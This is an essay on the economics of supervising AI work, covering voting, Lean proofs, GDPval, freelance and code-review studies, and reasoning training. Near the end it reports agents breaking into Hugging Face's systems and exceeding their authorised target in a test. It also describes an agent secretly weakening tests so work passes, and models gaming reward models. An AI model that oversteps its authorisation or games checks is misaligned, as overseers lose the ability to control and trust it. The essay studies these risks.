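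Majority voting, which needs no answer key, means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared it with a debate in which three copies of ChatGPT criticised one another's solutions to school mathematics problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, a debate using nine responses 83.0%, and a vote among nine separate responses 88.2%. Since the debate did worse than the vote with the same number of responses, its advantage over a single answer probably came from the extra attempts rather than the criticism.

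### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to every step of a very long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that write out the whole solution themselves usually fail with more than five or six disks.

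The researchers' system, MAKER, asks a model for one move at a time. Each call gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. The software makes at least three calls for each move and continues until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

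If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of *k* with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

A model that errs once in 1,000 steps would make about 1,000 mistakes in the full puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of choosing a wrong move to about one in a billion, which gives the system about a 99.9% chance of completing all the moves correctly. Even a model that errs once in ten steps could have a 95% chance of success with a lead of eight. But if the model is wrong more than half the time and tends to give the same wrong answer, requiring a larger lead makes that answer more likely to win.

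MAKER solved the puzzle with no wrong moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. The researchers estimated that more advanced reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more.

The formula assumes that a mistake on one attempt does not make the same mistake more likely on the next. In practice the model repeatedly made mistakes on some positions, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced this problem by discarding responses that reached 750 tokens or were in the wrong format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. An earlier version had tried to repair the format instead, but the first two votes were then both wrong more often.

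Other evidence suggests that many mistakes on such puzzles are random, the kind that voting removes. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit method for the same puzzle and shuffled the disks' labels so that they could not use memorised solutions. Their accuracy fell with length as one would expect from small random errors rather than from a sudden collapse of reasoning.

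MAKER is strong evidence that an unreliable model can be part of a very reliable system. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Each step also had one correct answer, so the software could count identical votes. Ten drafts of a letter to a client would all differ, and another model would have to judge which were equivalent. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. They chose it to test only whether models can carry out a given plan.

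### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics has a much stricter checker in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. Its software verifies that each step follows from what came before, and if a step fails, rejects it and shows where. A model using Lean therefore doesn't have to detect or locate errors itself, and it can try one correction after another without a person having to review each one.

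Anthropic reports that Claude used Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days and largely without human help. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify, and mathematicians had been working since 2024 to translate a proof into Lean. Because people had already proved the theorem, Claude's task required long, exact work more than discovery.

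Other results were new. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted related results the same day. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in both projects.

On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, claimed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published the proof only as Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he considered the written version unreadable, because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. He said that he was not yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out, and that his explanation of them "might make zero sense". He expected the Lean code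 to settle any doubts.

Without a checker, people would have little reason to accept a proof of that length from an author who could not fully explain it. With Lean, they only have to confirm that the theorem at the top is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof has no gaps or extra assumptions. The theorem's wording matters because Lean can correctly approve a theorem that is too weak. For example, Lean would accept an easy proof that every even number from 4 to 8 is the sum of two primes, but this would not prove Goldbach's conjecture, which also covers all larger even numbers.

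The proof has strong support but is not yet settled. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported on the day of the announcement that an independent project had started but not finished checking the roughly 175,000 files. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the proof was correct, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. By 26 November Mowshowitz was treating the hypothesis as proved. He also reported that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. None of these accounts describes a completed independent check. The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize also requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

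If the proof holds, a model and a mathematician have produced an argument of 17.4 million lines in which every step is right. Engadget reports that this took them six weeks. The model could make mistakes along the way because Lean could reject each faulty step before later steps relied on it. The result is strong evidence against the view that models which write one token at a time must drift into error on long tasks, but it does not support the view that a model can do without outside checks.

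### Work that no program can check exactly

Most office work has no equivalent of Lean. In the cost estimate for Hartley's warehouse in Lyon, for example, software can check that the lines add up to the total and, if someone has recorded that the client wants euros, that the prices are in euros. It cannot confirm that the job will take three weeks or that Hartley will accept the price. The company may learn that the estimate was wrong only when the work overruns or the client goes elsewhere.

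Dividing the estimate into small pieces makes more of it checkable. The model could list its assumptions separately, and software could compare the three-week estimate with records of earlier jobs. But that comparison can only show whether the estimate is unusual, and an unusual estimate may still be right if the job is unusual too.

A second model is the obvious substitute for a checker. It reads the first model's work as somebody else's text, and Tsui suggests that this could avoid part of the blind spot, since models correct a user's mistakes far more readily than the same mistakes in their own replies. A firm could get this benefit from a second copy of the same model, started in a new conversation.

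A second model is most useful when mistakes are arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. A person who saw all three answers would know that at least two were false, without knowing anything about Kalai.

Models may agree on a mistake when they share its cause. The same researchers asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, but in ten attempts DeepSeek-V3 always answered 2 or 3, so a majority vote would have given a wrong answer. Meta's assistant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got it wrong. One likely reason is that these models receive text as tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as individual letters. A different company's model can therefore share the fault. DeepSeek's reasoning model got the answer right by spelling out the word,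 which suggests that a model used to check another should work by a different method.

Different models can make the same mistake. They learn from much of the same text, so they may repeat the same popular misconception. They also receive the same instructions. If the employee forgets to mention that the Lyon warehouse has no loading bay, two or even ten models will probably all leave the cost of a crane out of the estimate. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used to grade tests sometimes mark a confident but wrong answer as correct.

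Some users find it helpful to consult a model from another company. Mowshowitz quotes one who recommends asking Google's Gemini Neon to criticise software written with Claude Opus, because it approaches problems differently. This is one user's impression from November 2026, not a measurement. People pay attention to disagreement between models because it gives an employee a good reason to check the answers, whereas models that agree may only have made the same mistake.

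A firm can find out how much its second model misses by giving it old work with known mistakes. The firm should use mistakes that its first model really made and that a customer or employee later discovered, because Tsui's models easily fixed errors he had planted but caught at most 10.8% of the ones they had made themselves. The test will still somewhat overstate how much the second model catches, because it leaves out the mistakes that nobody has found yet.

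## Why people still supervise the work

When a firm cannot rely on software or a second model to check a result, an employee has to check it, and the time she spends reduces what the model saves. Even a fast, cheap model that is usually right may not be worth using if its results take too long to check.

### When delegating saves time

The supervision cost formula becomes simpler if we ignore the price of the model and the damage from missed mistakes, and assume that a person who gets a bad result throws it away and does the task herself. Let *i*, *k* and *h* again be her times for instructing, checking and working alone, now in minutes, and let *s* be the probability that the result is good enough. On average, delegating takes her *i* + *k* + (1 − *s*)*h* minutes, which is less than *h* when

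*i* + *k* < *sh*.

For a two-hour task with 10 minutes of instruction and a 70% success rate, *sh* is 84 minutes, so checking must take less than 74 minutes for the model to save her time. If checking takes 80 minutes, she would be faster working alone, even though the model usually succeeds. If it takes 40, she saves an average of 34 minutes per task. The table shows how that saving changes if the model improves in different ways.

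| Improvement | Instruction | Checking | Success rate | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 min | 40 min | 70% | 34 min |
| Memory of earlier jobs | 2 min | 40 min | 70% | 42 min |
| Reliable self-checking | 10 min | 10 min | 70% | 64 min |
| Stronger model | 10 min | 40 min | 90% | 58 min |
| All three | 2 min | 10 min | 90% | 96 min |

These figures are invented, and memory would help more with a job that needs an hour of briefing. Memory can also raise the success rate, since a model that remembers that Hartley wants euros is less likely to use the wrong currency. But each improvement alone can save only a limited amount of time. Even a model that is always right saves only 70 of the 120 minutes if a person still spends 50 on instructions and checking.

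The formula underestimates the benefit of delegating when a bad draft is easy to fix. If repairs take 40 minutes, delegating takes at most 10 + 40 + 40 = 90 minutes, so it saves time even if every draft needs repair. This helps explain why people keep using models whose work they never accept unchanged.

The calculation is too optimistic about mistakes that nobody catches. Suppose that, in the first row of the table, she notices nine out of ten bad results. She then redoes 27% of the tasks, and 3% go out wrong. She spends an average of 82.4 minutes per task, but each missed mistake also does damage equivalent to *D* minutes of work. Delegating is worthwhile only if 0.03*D* is less than the 37.6 minutes she saves per task, which means the average missed mistake must do damage equivalent to less than about 21 hours of work. If she would sometimes make mistakes doing the tasks herself, *D* should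 include only the damage beyond what those mistakes would do.

She could also accept everything without checking, which would take an average of 10 + 0.3*D* minutes. This takes less time than checking whenever a mistake wastes less than about four and a half hours of work. We should therefore expect people to stop supervising first on tasks where mistakes waste little time, whether or not models are especially good at those tasks.

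### What review does to a 90-fold speed-up

OpenAI applied almost the same formula to real work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked professionals in 44 occupations to turn their past work into test tasks. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the models' work with a professional's, without being told which was which. On average, across the 220 tasks in the main comparison, a professional took 404 minutes to complete a task and an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's attempt.

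| Model | Win rate against the professional | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up with one attempt, then redo | Speed-up with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 finished its work 90 times as fast as a person. But the expert had to review every attempt and redo 61% of the tasks, which brought the average time per task to about 360 minutes and the speed-up to 12%. GPT-4o made the work slower. Asking GPT-4o repeatedly was even worse, because the expert would have to review an average of eight attempts to get one she preferred to a professional's work.

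By the same numbers, GPT-5's speed-up would have been 1.6 if its work had needed no review and the expert had somehow known which attempts to redo. Doubling its win rate to 78% would have raised the speed-up to 2.0. In 2025, then, lack of ability slowed the work more than review did. As models improve, review accounts for a larger share of the remaining time. A model that wins 90% of the time would have a speed-up of 2.6 with full review. Making it perfect would raise that to 3.6, while halving the review time instead would raise it to 4.1.

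The 12% figure probably understates GPT-5's usefulness. The graders were new to each task, whereas an employee who sets a task already knows what she wants. A model's work could also lose to an experienced professional's and still be usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing attempts, they called only 29% of them bad or worse, which is at most 18% of all GPT-5's work. If the expert redid only those attempts, the speed-up would be about 2.2x.

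However, the calculation leaves out the damage from missed mistakes. The experts called about 3% of the losing attempts catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. GPT-5 saved about 44 minutes per task, so one missed catastrophe in 500 tasks would cancel the saving if it did damage equal to more than about 370 hours of work.

These results are from 2025, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. Models have improved greatly since, so the balance has probably shifted towards checking.

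### Freelance projects

Larger jobs are harder to delegate. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly through Upwork. The projects include floor plans, product designs and animated advertisements, and the median one took 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

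In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The gain came partly from better models, but Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newer agents also had bigger budgets, up to 24 hours per project, and a separate "critic" agent that sent work back until it approved the result.

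At this success rate, whether the agent saves a client money depends on the price of running it. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. The average project had cost $633, so an agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time saves about $100 per attempt before its running costs, if it is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects. A client would lose money if the agent spent its whole budget each time, even if checking the work were free. But subscribers pay much less than the prices used to calculate that budget. In December 2026 Mowshowitz quoted an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 monthly plan includes $2,460 worth of use of the later Fable 5.2. At that discount, $150 of use costs about $12.

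Clients may need longer to check an agent's work than the 11.4 minutes per project that evaluators needed in the original study. The evaluators could compare each project with a finished professional version, which a client who needs the agent would not have.

The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge in place of human evaluators. The judge opened and inspected the files, and the researchers tuned it to match the human pass rate on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8% and people passed 8.33%. Human evaluators therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it approved and at least 56% of the Opus ones. The judge ranked the models correctly, so it could help a firm choose between them, but a firm that sent clients whatever it approved would mostly be sending bad work.

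In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and provide realistic pictures of it. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge that looks only at the picture will miss these flaws. To catch them, the judge must open the 3D model in the right software and use it competently, which is one of the skills agents are worst at.

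Each brief for these projects comes with all the files and information a professional needs, so an agent cannot fail because it has forgotten a client's preferences from last month. Perfect error detection would help more than memory. The agent could deliver its 16 good projects out of 100 without anyone checking them and hand back the other 84, which people would still have to do.

### An employer's own standard

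The freelance index and GDPval both leave out much of what makes a job hard to hand over to AI. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people, and the freelance index excludes teamwork and projects that require contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

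Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, where the models had to find the context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, with an average score of 65% on the staff's grading criteria. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors to both, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

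A manager might have to fix something in every piece of work from a model that scores 65%, because the score isn't the share of work she could accept unchanged. If the faults are quick to find and easy to fix, the model still saves her a lot of time, but it hasn't taken over her job, because she remains responsible for every piece.

### A company that doubled its output

Agents do the most work in software, where the effort of checking them is also easiest to see. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measures output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

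The company reached its target after ten months. The average developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The pull requests also got larger, so developers were not just splitting the same work into more pieces. Other things changed at the company during those months, and He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI made each developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure, and that the gain grew as people used the tools more.

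The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

In the delegation formula, the company kept *k* down partly by letting people check less. That could be sensible if AI reviewers catch what people used to catch, or if the missing human reviews had caught little. But the company could also be accumulating damage it hasn't noticed yet. Neither the share of changes that developers later had to undo nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss code that works now and is hard to change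 later.

When people reviewed AI-written code, the time from the first human review to acceptance was about 20% longer than for other changes of similar size by the same developer. He and colleagues found no increase in the number of review rounds, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that found an 11.8% increase. It also cites a study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review.

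*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) compared developers' use of AI for review with how much difficulty they had with the volume of code to review, and found no evidence that AI review removes the extra burden. This is only a correlation, and interviews suggested that teams may adopt AI review because they already have too much to read, which would hide some of its benefit.

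Studies disagree widely on how AI affects developers' speed. In experiments cited by He and colleagues, developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. But in the METR trial that Patel raised with Amodei, which they also cite, early-2025 tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%. They suggest that the age of the code explains some of the difference. At their company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance.

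The delegation formula suggests one reason. A developer who has worked on a program for years can change it quickly, so *h* is small, but she would have to explain many things about it to a model, so *i* is large. A model with a good memory would help her more than it would help someone starting a new program. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so memory may explain only part of the gap.

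### Disruption with people still in charge

The same company's experience is also good evidence that chat models have already disrupted some work. By April 2026 it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Adopting AI increased managers' output most, by about 86%, probably because many of them had written little code before. The tools therefore changed who did the work and how fast, even though none of the developers had an agent that could replace them.

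The company's monthly spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. That is still a small part of what a developer costs. He and his colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it had unlimited access to the tools and many new repositories, so most firms have probably gained less.

OpenAI's own research depends even more on agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* gives the company's figures from September 2026. If employees spent an entire eight-hour workday supervising, each agent-workday would get about 2 hours 35 minutes of human attention. Employees also do other work, so the real amount must be lower. An agent-workday measures effort, some of which may produce nothing useful. OpenAI said people still set its research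 priorities and judge the results.

People also step in during the work. OpenAI reported in the same month that more than half of its agents' successful research tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The figure does not measure how much help each task needed, which could have been anything from a one-line answer to an hour of debugging.

The Tribune reports that OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers. Six months after opening an account, users were sending about 50% more messages a day than in their first month and trying twice as many kinds of task. This increase suggests that they find the supervision worth their time.

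Early signs also appear in the labour market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that clients were combining tasks in new ways. It also found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours of work. Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings, and more hours on AI-related projects would not help a freelancer whose kind of work is disappearing.

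### What memory and error detection would leave for people to do

People supervise models for several reasons, and better memory would mainly help with one of them, missing context. Biancotti and Camassa (2023), who worked at the Bank of Italy, described this problem in *Loquacity and Visible Emotion* when GPT-4 was new. They asked ChatGPT to write a policy brief for the bank's board. When they told it to read about the board and suggest a suitable style, it recommended "loquacity and visible emotion", apparently because of a website run by a British cultural-training consultancy. It later took "economics and finance" to mean two industries, which is not what the board would have meant.

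ChatGPT produced a usable outline after two prompts, but the full text was superficial, even after its users asked for a longer version. They concluded that ChatGPT sped up the work, but that the expert supervision it needed offset part of the gain. Their sense of what the board would accept came from more than twenty years of combined experience at the bank. Some of that knowledge could go into a file of notes, and a current model would probably make better use of it than GPT-4 did.

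GPT-5 still had this problem. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Memory can supply such details if the model has seen them before, but it can't supply a decision that nobody has made. For example, an employee may realise that she wants to offer a discount only when she reads the estimate for Hartley, and the model couldn't have learned that from records of earlier jobs.

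Better checking can catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed and improve the work itself. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them, it did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, so most still had them even though the model almost always checked its work.

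Even a reliable self-check saves no time until people have good reason to trust it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the results a model approves are wrong, a firm must check about 300 approved results and find no mistakes. A model with a 1% error rate would pass that test only 5% of the time (0.99^300 is about 0.05). A busy support department can check that many results within days, but a firm that writes 20 cost estimates a month would need over a year. By then it would probably have switched to a newer model and would have to start again.

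Even if agents recognised all their failures, people would still have to do most of the freelance projects, because agents lack the ability to do them well. In Mazeika and colleagues' original tests, 45.6% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, and 35.7% were incomplete. An agent could catch many of the incomplete ones just by looking, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Turning a childlike drawing into a professional one is much harder, because it takes more skill.

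People would still be legally responsible for the work even if the model never made a mistake. The New York lawyers who cited invented cases in 2023 had to explain themselves to a judge because they had filed the brief. A doctor who signs a prescription or an engineer who approves a bridge is similarly responsible. Better error detection could reduce the time people spend checking work before they sign it, but only a change in the law or in professional rules can remove the need for a signature. Customers may also insist that a person be responsible even where the law does not require it.

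Finally, an agent that can do a job may still do something its employer never authorised. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the figures come from OpenAI's own launch announcement and the test covers one kind of situation. Other tests could well give a different result.

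Memory does little to stop an agent from exceeding its instructions, because it can do so even with the instructions in front of it. An ordinary error check may not help either. If an agent secretly weakens a program's tests so that the program passes, the software reports a success. The firm needs a separate check on the agent's actions, or permissions that prevent some of them.

Limiting an agent's permissions also creates work for people. A support agent that may only draft refunds cannot give away the company's money, but an employee has to approve every refund, which adds to *k*. The company could let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 without approval and send larger ones to a person. That limits the loss on any single refund, though someone still has to watch the total.

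## Whether memory and checking come from more training or from added parts

The original dispute was about whether abilities such as self-checking would come from training or from software around the model, and the answer depends on what counts as scaling. In either case, a model that checks its own work saves an employee time.

### Four routes to one ability

Suppose a model adds up the lines of Hartley's cost estimate incorrectly. Developers could make this less likely in four ways.

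| Route | How it could help | Does it count as scaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining | The model makes fewer mistakes in arithmetic | Yes, on any definition |
| Reasoning training | The model gets into the habit of redoing its sums | Yes, if scaling includes reinforcement learning |
| More computation per answer | The model adds the lines five times and takes the most common total | Only if scaling includes computation at the time of answering |
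| A harness | Ordinary software adds the lines | No, on most definitions |

Whether scaling has been enough therefore depends on what counts as scaling. If only pretraining counts, it was not enough for checking, since o1 scored far above GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss. If the first three routes count, scaling has supplied much of the ability to check, but products still keep lasting memory in notes outside the model. If even the harness counts, the claim that scaling is enough rules out little except a new kind of network.

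Memory differs from checking because the events a model must remember happen after training. No training before Monday can teach a model what an employee will say about Hartley on Monday. Earlier training can only make the model better at writing and using notes; the record itself has to be made while people use the model.

### Newman on finished texts

Newman's *Process vs. Product* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that size alone would teach a model to revise its work. It argues that developers have trillions of words of finished text but very little text about how people produced it. A model can read the Sherlock Holmes stories and working programs, but not a record of how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots or how programmers debugged the code. Children learn long multiplication by practising a procedure rather than studying a list of products, and GPT-4 failed in all ten attempts to multiply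 3,523 by 5,573.

Pretraining also gives no extra weight to the words that matter most, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Newman cites a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once every twenty or thirty words, so most of the training is on style.

Real work doesn't proceed one word at a time either. A textbook author may notice that the concept she is explaining depends on one she planned to introduce later, and go back to the outline. Newman doubted that a harness could handle this by dividing the job into steps beforehand, because the need to go back becomes clear only during the work.

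He suggested two sources of training data about process. One was recordings of people working. Google had trained a programming tool on the sequence of programmers' edits. Starting from a blank file, the tool wrote a working skeleton first and added features later. But such recordings miss what programmers think between edits, and a model that imitates people will probably not surpass them.

The other source was trial and error, which had taken DeepMind's program AlphaGo past the best human Go players. The difficulty was grading the results, since judging which of a million novels is best is much harder than telling who won a game of Go.

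Newman called language models a side track on the way to general intelligence. He listed ways he could be wrong. One was that models would learn to talk themselves through a complex thought process, perhaps with help from suitable training examples, but he was fairly sceptical of this.

### How reasoning training produces checking

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did much of what Newman had doubted. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* claims that, through reinforcement learning, o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one wasn't working. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a method of this kind in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first version, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and learned without any human examples of how to reason:

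1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer and an instruction to write out its reasoning before answering.
2. It makes 16 separate attempts.
3. Software checks each final answer, or runs a program against test cases. It rewards correct answers and the required format, and ignores the content of the reasoning.
4. The software compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group by calculating its advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean)/(standard deviation).
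5. Training adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The reward doesn't depend on whether an attempt includes a recheck. But suppose 6 attempts do include one and 3 of those are right, while only 1 of the other 10 is right. The attempts with a recheck then have an average advantage of 0.58 and the others −0.35, so the model becomes more likely to recheck. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them, so the method needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

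DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per round, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's reasoning grew steadily longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common. In one attempt, the model broke off halfway through an equation with nested square roots and started over.

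R1-Zero also mixed English with Chinese and was weak at ordinary writing. DeepSeek made R1 by adding thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and more rounds of training, some of which used reward models to judge helpfulness. It didn't use reward models for reasoning tasks because a language model can learn to get high scores from them without giving better answers. The method therefore worked best on tasks where Newman's grading problem didn't arise.

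### Did the training create the habit?

The pretrained model that DeepSeek started from already had some of this habit. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested it on 500 mathematics questions and found that it wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". Reinforcement learning made these phrases more frequent, but answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate, and a model can write "wait" without finding an error.

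*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model needs before this training can help. The models played Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, each with about 3 billion parameters, started with similarly low scores. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

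Before reinforcement learning began, Qwen often checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some successful attempts. Greater size did not fully solve the problem, because a Llama model with 70 billion parameters still seldom backtracked.

When the researchers started by showing the small Llama model examples of backtracking and checking, it caught up with Qwen. Meaningless filler of the same length didn't help. Examples that used these habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, so the habits mattered more than the solutions.

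Gandhi and colleagues ran the most direct test of Newman's argument by changing Llama's pretraining text. They first examined 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections and found that even there, writers rarely checked their results or backtracked. They then trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text with frequent checking and backtracking. After reinforcement learning, this model again matched Qwen, while a version trained on text with little checking or backtracking improved only slightly.

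These experiments used small models and mostly one game. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives examples of checking and backtracking that appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after reinforcement learning alone, so special preparation isn't always necessary. But that model had already been trained for conversation, and a few examples don't show how often it did this.

Newman was largely right about the problem. Finished texts contain little checking, and making models bigger was not enough to make up for this, but training them by trial and error with a reliable grader was. He was wrong to call language models a side track, because that training depended on habits the models had already learned in pretraining. Those who favour general methods can fairly point out that nobody gave R1-Zero a rule for when to check.

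### How far more reinforcement learning can go

Ord thinks the gains that reasoning training can produce with little computation are nearly exhausted. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), he compares two graphs of o1's scores on the AIME. With 100 times as much computation per answer, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Both scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of computation, but the slope for reinforcement learning was about half as steep. By this reckoning, reinforcement learning needs a 10,000-fold increase to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in computation per answer.

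Companies could afford the first gains from reinforcement learning because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in it raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

Ord concludes that most future gains from this method will come from longer reasoning. A company pays for training once but for reasoning with every answer, so longer reasoning would raise the cost of running the model, *c* in the supervision cost formula, on every piece of work.

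Denain, in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that much of the benefit comes from longer reasoning but considers the 10,000-fold figure uncertain, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its graphs and the graphs had few points. A better method can also change the slope. In one study, an improved kind of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of the method DeepSeek used, though on a much smaller scale than o1. Reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before, however much computation they used per answer.

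He also argues that the cost of longer reasoning is temporary. A model from April 2025 used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark, while one from that December used 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold each year, but cautions that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than on real work.

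Both can be right for different customers, because a firm that needs the newest ability immediately pays for all the extra reasoning, while one that can wait a year may pay a fifth or a tenth as much. OpenAI's pretraining also improved sharply in 2026, so progress since Ord wrote does not settle his claim about reinforcement learning.

### Herd's case for surrounding the model

Newman wanted different training, but Seth Herd wanted to add parts. Herd had spent about twenty years studying how the brain controls its own thinking. In 2023 he compared a language model to a person with excellent automatic language but no episodic memory and no executive function, the ability to direct one's own thinking towards a goal. He proposed using a harness to supply both.

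In Herd's design, software stores the user's goal and prompts the model to divide it into smaller ones. After each step, the software prompts the model separately to judge whether the result is good enough, then either tries again or moves on. It also saves a record of every step and retrieves the records most like the current situation.

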